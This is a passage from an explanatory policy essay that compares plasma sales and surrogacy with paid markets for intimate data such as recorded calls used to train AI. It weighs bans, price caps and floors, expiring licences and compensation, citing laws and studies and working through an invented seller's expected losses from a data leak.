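Treating surrogates better doesn't remove the physical danger. *Severe maternal and neonatal morbidity among gestational carriers* (Velez et al., 2024) examined more than 860,000 births of single babies in Ontario, including 806 to gestational surrogates. Severe complications, such as heavy bleeding or dangerously high blood pressure, affected 7.8% of the surrogates, compared with 4.3% of women who had used IVF to have their own child and 2.3% of women who had conceived without help. Surrogates remained at higher risk after the researchers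 adjusted for differences in health and income.

Canada allows only unpaid surrogacy, so these women took the extra risk without a fee. The study also left out twins, which make a pregnancy more dangerous. Indian clinics often implanted several embryos to improve the chance of success, and in Anand, Hibino met many surrogates who were expecting twins and were afraid of the birth. ESHRE, the European society of fertility specialists, now accepts only one embryo at a time in surrogacy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Commercial baby deals ‘result in exploitation’*.

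### The call for abolition

In July 2025 Reem Alsalem, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls, called for an international treaty to prohibit all surrogacy, paid or unpaid. In *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls* (2025), she recommends punishing clinics, agencies and the people who commission a child, but not surrogates. She argues that commercial surrogacy is the sale of a child, and that a surrogate's consent can't justify it, just as a victim's consent is no defence to human trafficking.

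Alsalem received about 120 written submissions and consulted 78 people online, including surrogates, intended parents, doctors and agencies. She also used published research, though she considered little of it reliable. Some of the abuses she describes are appalling. In Georgia, for example, traffickers reportedly confined at least 100 women and took their eggs. Testimony and news reports can show that such abuses happen, but not how common they are, since people with a grievance or a cause are more likely to write in.

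Her use of psychological research is less careful. Alsalem cites a study of 50 Indian women, evidently Lamba and colleagues', as evidence that surrogates suffer more depression, but leaves out its finding that handing over the baby didn't add to the depression. She then states that no regulation can fully prevent the harm that separation may cause, citing a submission to her own inquiry.

NELFA's *Simplifying surrogacy doesn't help anyone* (2025), from a European network of LGBTIQ family associations, accuses the UN special rapporteur of excluding families formed through surrogacy. The Progress Educational Trust's *The UN special rapporteur's report on surrogacy*, by a law teacher, similarly criticises her sources as selective. Associazione Luca Coscioni (2025), an Italian campaign group, points out that her recommendations are not a UN decision and are not binding.

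Some of the researchers Alsalem cites disagree with her. Polina Vlasenko, who has studied surrogacy in Ukraine and Georgia, told IPS that surrogacy is one of the few jobs a woman can combine with looking after her own child full-time (*New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy*, 2025). Sharvari Karandikar, who has interviewed surrogates in India, said that "blanket bans do not work" and asked for long-term health cover and better oversight of doctors.

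Alsalem argues that regulation has already failed. At a press conference recorded in the United Nations' *SURROGACY GENDER VIOLENCE*, she said that it hadn't protected surrogates and had tended to increase demand, though she acknowledged that there was little evidence. Traffickers have reportedly brought foreign surrogates into Greece even though it regulates surrogacy. But much of the most damning evidence about ordinary clinics comes from India when its guidelines weren't binding, so it doesn't show whether regulation works.

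### Changing one's mind after the birth

In Britain the woman who gives birth is the child's legal mother, and no court will enforce a surrogacy contract against her. The intended parents need a court order to become the legal parents, and the surrogate can't validly agree to it until six weeks after the birth. Some surrogates have refused to cooperate, but Wilkinson reports that this is thought to be rare. In Ukraine, according to Alsalem, a surrogate loses all parental rights while she is still pregnant.

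American state courts have ruled differently on paid surrogacy. In the 1988 case of Baby M, New Jersey's supreme court invalidated a paid contract because it amounted to selling a child. The surrogate, Mary Beth Whitehead, had supplied the egg and wanted to keep the baby. The court recognised her as the mother but left the child with the father and let her visit. Five years later, California's supreme court sided with the intended parents in a gestational case, in which the surrogate carried an embryo that came from them.

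Anderson's argument supports the British rule, because a woman who can change her mind doesn't have to treat her love for the child as a breach of contract. Satz also wanted courts to refuse to enforce these contracts, to strengthen the surrogate's position. Until surrogacy is abolished, Alsalem would allow the transfer of parental rights only after the birth, with time for the surrogate to reconsider.

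Intended parents can reasonably object that they may be the child's only genetic parents, that they may have spent years trying to have it, and that a dispute can leave a newborn without a settled home. Reformers in Britain have proposed making intended parents the legal parents from birth. A mother who has agreed to an adoption can also change her mind after the birth but, unlike a surrogate, she didn't conceive the child for the adopters. The current British rule still seems better while so few surrogates use it, because it protects all of them from being forced to part with a child.

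A legal right to keep the child would have been of little use at the clinic Saravanan studied, because a woman who used it would have lost 71% of her fee. Blazier and Janssens suggest paying surrogates every month whatever the outcome. A Dutch government committee proposed the same thing, but a minister rejected it in 2019. With monthly payments, a woman who lost a pregnancy after six months would keep two thirds of her fee instead of 16%, and the money would look less like the price of a baby.

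To be able to go home at night or refuse a caesarean, those surrogates needed their own copy of the contract and, as Saravanan recommends, a clinic that didn't also broker the arrangement. Monthly pay or double the fee wouldn't have given them either freedom. A woman who carries her sister-in-law's child without pay needs an independent doctor just as much, and someone outside the family she can safely say no to.

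## What plasma and surrogacy suggest for the rules on paid data

Plasma, surrogacy and intimate data differ in ways that affect which rules would suit each of them.

| | Plasma | Surrogacy | Intimate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily risk | Usually mild at first, unknown after years | Sometimes severe | Almost none; the main risks are exposure and fraud |
| Does the sale use the thing up? | Yes, but the body makes more | Yes, nine months of pregnancy | No, and buyers can copy it |
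| Can the seller undo the sale? | No, but she can stop selling | Partly, where she can still keep the child | Partly, if everyone with a copy deletes it |
| Who else does it affect? | Patients, if the plasma is infected | The child and the surrogate's family | Friends, relatives and other workers |
| Who benefits besides the seller? | Patients and drug companies | Intended parents and clinics | AI developers and their users |
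| Who screens and limits sellers? | Centres test them, and the law limits visits | Clinics, under rules that vary by country | Marketplaces, mainly for quality |

### Which lessons carry over

The American limit of two plasma donations a week gives the body some time to replace what it has lost. Two may be too many, but a weekly limit makes sense because the body recovers. Waiting between recordings doesn't undo the copying of a voice. Some models can imitate a speaker from only a few seconds of audio, so the first recording creates most of the risk of impersonation and the fiftieth adds hardly any. A weekly limit on recorded calls would still do some good, because each call may contain new confidences and the seller would keep other calls private. But protecting sellers from impersonation requires limits on who holds the recordings and for how long.

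Plasma companies paid frequent sellers for decades before anyone ran a randomised trial of how frequent selling affected their general health. People who sell data could wait even longer for evidence, because harm is harder to trace to a sale. Someone who faints after giving plasma can suspect the procedure caused it. But if a fraudster calls a data seller's mother using a clone of the seller's voice, nobody can easily tell whether the clone was made from recordings the seller sold or from a holiday video. To measure the risk of selling, researchers would have to follow sellers and similar people who had sold no data, and count the frauds in each group.

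The lessons about when to pay carry over best to data, because they depend on the contract rather than the body. Some plasma centres pay most for the second visit of the week, and the surrogacy clinic Saravanan studied held back 71% of the fee until the surrogate handed over the baby. Under both arrangements, people lose money if they stop. A data marketplace could avoid this by paying for each call as it arrives.

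The evidence that plasma money helps people is less relevant to data. A plasma seller can earn another $60 next week, but a developer may want only a few hours of recordings from each speaker, so losing the chance to sell recordings would usually cost people less income. A shortage of recordings would also harm outsiders less than a shortage of plasma medicines, without which patients can die. But governments' best reason for restricting plasma and surrogacy is physical danger, and selling a recording involves almost none.

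Britain lets a surrogate change her mind after the birth, and the rule affects few intended parents because surrogates rarely use it. A right to have recordings deleted would probably put little burden on developers overall for the same reason. But deleting recordings wouldn't remove their influence on a model already trained on them.

### Between a ban and a free market

In *Market-Inalienability*, the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues that people cannot flourish if every part of life is in principle for sale. She calls something market-inalienable if people may not sell it, even if they may give it away. But she also sees a problem with banning sales. According to Stanford University's description of her book *Contested Commodities*, desperately poor people may want to sell what better-off people find abhorrent, and Radin blames this conflict mainly on inequality. Her answer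 is incomplete commodification, the idea Rössler applies to data. It lets people buy and sell some contested things, but only under careful regulation. An employer, for example, may buy labour but must obey safety rules and let workers quit.

Illinois has had a rule of this sort for biometric data since 2008. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, a company may buy such data if it first tells the person in writing what it will use the data for and how long it will keep it, and gets a written release. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of last dealing with the person, whichever comes first. The company may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the data even with the person's consent, though consent can allow it to disclose the data to someone else.

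So a woman in Chicago may sell a scan of her face to a developer, but a marketplace that buys the same scan may not resell it. That would protect her from unknown buyers, but it would be awkward for the existing trade because most developers don't want to deal with individuals. Fennell (2009) points out in *Adjusting Alienability* that limits on sale can change decisions people make long before any sale. A firm that can't resell face scans has less reason to collect them.

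The words "otherwise profit" are harder to apply. In *BIPA Section 15(c) claims*, the lawyer David Oberly describes a trend of class actions that rely on this part of the act and asks what profiting means. A developer that trains a model on face scans and charges people to use it arguably profits from the scans without selling them. If the act is read that broadly, most purchases of biometric data would be pointless, since companies rarely buy it without hoping to make money from it. The act may not apply to ordinary recorded calls, because it covers voiceprints, which identify a speaker, and a recording is not necessarily a voiceprint.

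The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the European Union's institutions on privacy, has been much less willing to accept a market. The EDPS's *Opinion 4/2017* (2017) concerned a draft law to protect consumers who get digital services in return for their data. The EDPS welcomed the protection but objected to treating data as payment. The EDPS wrote that there might well be a market for personal data, "just like there is ...", but argued that legislators shouldn't endorse it because nobody can turn a fundamental right into a simple commercial transaction, even with their own data.

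The philosopher Luciano Floridi, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Do You Own Your Data?*, says that his data is his in the way his liver is, because it is part of what makes him who he is. That is a reason to take the comparison with organs seriously. But unlike a kidney seller, who loses the kidney, someone who publishes a memoir for money still has a right to privacy. If that right consists of control over one's information, it could include accepting money for some of that information.

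The EDPS argues more convincingly elsewhere in the opinion that consumers know what they are giving up when they pay money, but not when they provide data. This is a reason to make companies explain what consumers are giving up. The Markkula Center, which places data somewhere between vital organs and commodities, also asks for much better informed consent. When the EU adopted the law in 2019, it protected consumers who provide data instead of money while stating that personal data is not a commodity.

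### Bans on sale and bans on payment

If a ban on sale works, nobody exploits sellers or tempts them with money, and marketplaces stop selling secrets about the sellers' friends. But sellers lose the income, including those who understood the risks and wanted the deal. Developers can also buy recordings abroad more easily than a country short of plasma can import it, because recordings don't have to be kept frozen.

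New Jersey adopted such a ban on June 30, 2026, two days after legislators introduced the bill. The ban covers data that reveals a person's health, religion or sex life, among other things, and biometric data that could identify them. Faegre Drinker's *New Jersey Enacts Sweeping Data Broker and Data Collector Registration Law* (2026) notes that the ban applies even if the person consents. The penalty can reach $50,000 per record.

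The ban would be awkward to apply to recorded calls, because only some of them reveal sensitive information. A call about a malignant lump does, but a call about football doesn't, unless the voice itself counts as biometric data. To separate them, a marketplace would need people or software to review every call, which would not improve privacy.

The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 5328* (2026) defines a data broker as someone who sells data about people they have no direct relationship with. A marketplace has a direct relationship with its sellers, but not with the friends they call. Kelly Brandmeyer, in *Data Brokers & Beyond*, explains that the $50,000 penalty applies to brokers and to firms that supply them. A marketplace that sold a call directly to a developer might therefore risk the penalty for what the call revealed about the friend, but not about the seller. This difference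 may be unintended, but the friend does have the stronger complaint.

Courts may not have to decide this soon. Faegre Drinker mentions a report that the governor's administration won't enforce the law until legislators fix its defects. At the end of September, firms that supply voter data to political campaigns were asking for a replacement law. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* that one of them, Data Trust, said it might have to drop New Jersey from its national voter file. These firms object mainly to the fines and to registration fees of up to $1.5 million a year, and paid recordings don't seem to have come up.

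EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026) lists Maryland as the only other state to ban the sale of all sensitive data, while Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of some kinds. In September Delaware limited such sales to data that is "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). A data marketplace could argue that its users request the sale. Vermont's new law on data about brain activity relies instead on consent, purpose limits and risk assessments, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

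Vietnam bans the sale of personal data, sensitive or not. Global Law Experts notes that the ban doesn't apply where other laws allow a sale. Since January 2026, fines for buying or selling personal data can reach ten times what the violator gained, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Trading personal data faces tenfold fines under Vietnam’s new privacy law* (2026). A firm that cared only about money would still trade if it thought its chance of being caught was below 10%.

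A ban on paying for data but not on collecting it, like Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans, lets companies keep collecting data from anyone who will provide it for free. It removes the temptation of money and the discomfort of putting a price on private life, but it makes exploitation worse because the people who provide the data get no share of the gain. India's ban on surrogacy fees may also have shifted pressure onto women whose relatives want a baby. Something similar could happen with data if an employer asked staff to "volunteer" their calls.

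### Caps, floors and bargaining

A price cap addresses undue inducement by making the offer less tempting, but it worsens exploitation because the developer keeps the money the seller loses. A price floor gives sellers more of the gain, but the larger sum is harder for a poor person to refuse and attracts more people who would record their friends.

Choosing a price therefore means favouring one objection over the other. But by Emanuel's reasoning, a regulator could deal with undue inducement by making the sale safe, and then let the price rise. A cap does not make the sale safer. Ambuehl's experiments with insects and cash also did not support the idea that caps protect people from their own mistakes.

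Collective bargaining can raise the price without a regulator having to guess the right price, and sellers can also bargain over the licence. It can also address one kind of harm to others. The twins Anna and Beth each sold for $33 because each expected the other to sell. If they had bargained together, they would have refused anything below $94 each, and the developer would not have bought their data, which was worth only $125 to it in total. But collective bargaining does nothing for people outside the group, and higher pay can still be an undue inducement. In the United States, self-employed people who agree on a common price also risk breaking antitrust law, so sellers might need an exemption.

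### When a fairer market can survive

A rule that makes data more expensive could leave sellers with no buyers. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, studied when this happens under one such rule. They call a market fair when its data represents different groups of people in set proportions, which is separate from fair pay.

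In their model, suppliers decide how much data to produce about each group, and buyers pay for accurate predictions. The marketplace pools the data and divides the revenue according to what each supplier adds. Under the fairness rule, it rejects any supplier whose data doesn't have the required proportions. A model trained on n samples from a group has an accuracy for that group of

Z − α / n^β

Here Z is the highest accuracy possible, and α and β determine how quickly accuracy improves with more data. Each extra sample improves accuracy less than the one before.

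As an invented example, let Z be 1, α be 50 and β be 1, so that 500 hours of speech give 90% accuracy. An hour of English costs $20, all of which goes to the speaker, and an hour of Welsh costs $60. Buyers would pay $2,000 in total for perfect accuracy in Welsh, which is too little for anyone to record the language. The marketplace then requires equal amounts of both languages.

| Value of perfect accuracy in English | Suppliers' profit without the rule | Suppliers' profit with the rule |
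|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | About $530 | Nobody records anything |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | About $62,000 |
| $10 million | $9.8 million | $9.6 million |

In the smallest market, the rule leaves Welsh speakers no better off and deprives English speakers of a model they would otherwise have had. In the largest, it costs suppliers only 2% of their profit. Chaintreau and colleagues prove that both results generalise. For any proportions a marketplace requires, some market would collapse under them. But as the potential value of at least one group's data grows without limit, the share of each participant's gains lost to the rule shrinks towards zero. Equal proportions are also safe whenever suppliers already find it worthwhile to record every group.

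The model probably overestimates the cost, because it assumes that English recordings don't help a machine learn Welsh at all. It also assumes that every supplier records both languages, when suppliers who each specialize in one could together produce a balanced collection.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what minimum pay would do, though Chaintreau and colleagues did not study it. In the $100,000 market without the fairness rule, suppliers buy 500 hours of English at $20 an hour. A floor of $80 would leave half of those hours unsold but raise speakers' total earnings from $10,000 to $20,000. In the $5,000 market, nobody would buy anything at that price. A floor therefore suits a large, established business such as expert grading better than a new attempt to record a rare language.

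### Review, time limits and compensation

Emanuel assumes that someone has rejected the dangerous offers before sellers see the money, and an independent review of risks would do this. Reviewers could also require the marketplace to tell sellers what it knows about leaks. A review costs about the same for a small marketplace as for a large one, so it could drive out small buyers and leave sellers with fewer offers, which makes exploitation more likely. Marketplaces that choose and pay their own reviewers may choose lenient ones. The history of plasma suggests that reviewers should keep checking after they approve a scheme, because some harms take years to appear.

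Expiring licences and deletion on request both make consent less risky for sellers. An expiring licence protects sellers who forget they sold their data, and a right to deletion lets them act as soon as they change their minds. New Jersey's law requires companies that rely on consent to make it as easy to withdraw as to give, and to stop using the data within 15 days of a withdrawal. Such rights are useful only if sellers can't sign them away in a licence. Radin, in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, argues that companies turn basic rights into commodities when they use fine print to waive them, and an "irrevocable" licence in an app's terms fits that description well.

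Both rules lower what a developer will pay, which is hardest on people who need money now. They also create a privacy risk. To delete Ramelio Hill's calls, a marketplace has to keep a list of which files contain his voice, and anyone who stole that list could use it to find his recordings. *On data markets as a means to privacy protection*, an ethical evaluation from Delft University of Technology, argues more generally that data markets must collect extra data to function. It concludes that the EU should strengthen its existing privacy regulators instead of relying on such markets, but adds that limiting who may trade and what data they may trade would make the markets less harmful.

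Compensation for later misuse deals with harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose each stored recording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, and a leak costs the seller $10,000. A marketplace that had to pay for leaks would pay an average of about $10 a year per recording, which would give it a good reason to delete files it no longer needed. However, the promise of compensation might make people less careful about what they sell. Victims would also struggle to prove which company had leaked their voice. A fund that all marketplaces paid into could compensate them without that proof, but careful companies would then help pay for leaks at careless ones.

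### Ten hours of Rosa's calls

Rosa, an invented seller, records ten hours of calls with her brother, who has agreed to it. A developer offers $20 an hour for a permanent licence. She would accept $10 an hour to cover her time and her unease about strangers listening, but she doesn't know about the risk of a leak. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year and the file exists for 30 years, the chance of a leak at some point is

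1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3%

If each leak causes a $10,000 loss, the average loss is about $296. A licence that expires after two years, with the file deleted on time, reduces the average loss to about $20. But suppose the developer will pay only $14 an hour for that licence.

| Rule | Rosa's pay | Her gain if leaks never happen | Her average gain with the risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $100 | −$196 |
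| Ban on sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cap of $12 an hour | $120 | $20 | −$276 |
| Floor of $80 an hour, if she finds a buyer | $800 | $700 | $404 |
| Two-year licence | $140 | $40 | $20 |

The cap is the worst rule for Rosa, because she still sells and takes the same risk for less money. She would refuse to sell under a cap of $9 an hour, so it would protect her from the leak only by acting as a ban for her. The floor looks best, but if it halves the hours that developers buy, she has only an even chance of selling anything. The expiring licence gives her a small gain either way, and after two years she may be able to sell the calls again.

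Rosa is better off with a ban than with no rules if the chance of a leak is above roughly 1 in 3,000 a year. Below that, a ban takes away a deal that would have been good for her. Nobody has published the chance of a leak for any data marketplace, but a regulator could require marketplaces to report leaks so that it can be calculated.

Rosa's brother is in most of the same recordings but gets nothing in any row of the table. If a leak would also cost him $10,000, neither the cap nor the floor changes his average loss of $296 whenever Rosa sells, while the two-year licence reduces it to $20. A marketplace could also pay him for his half of the conversation, but it would then have to ask him for his own release.
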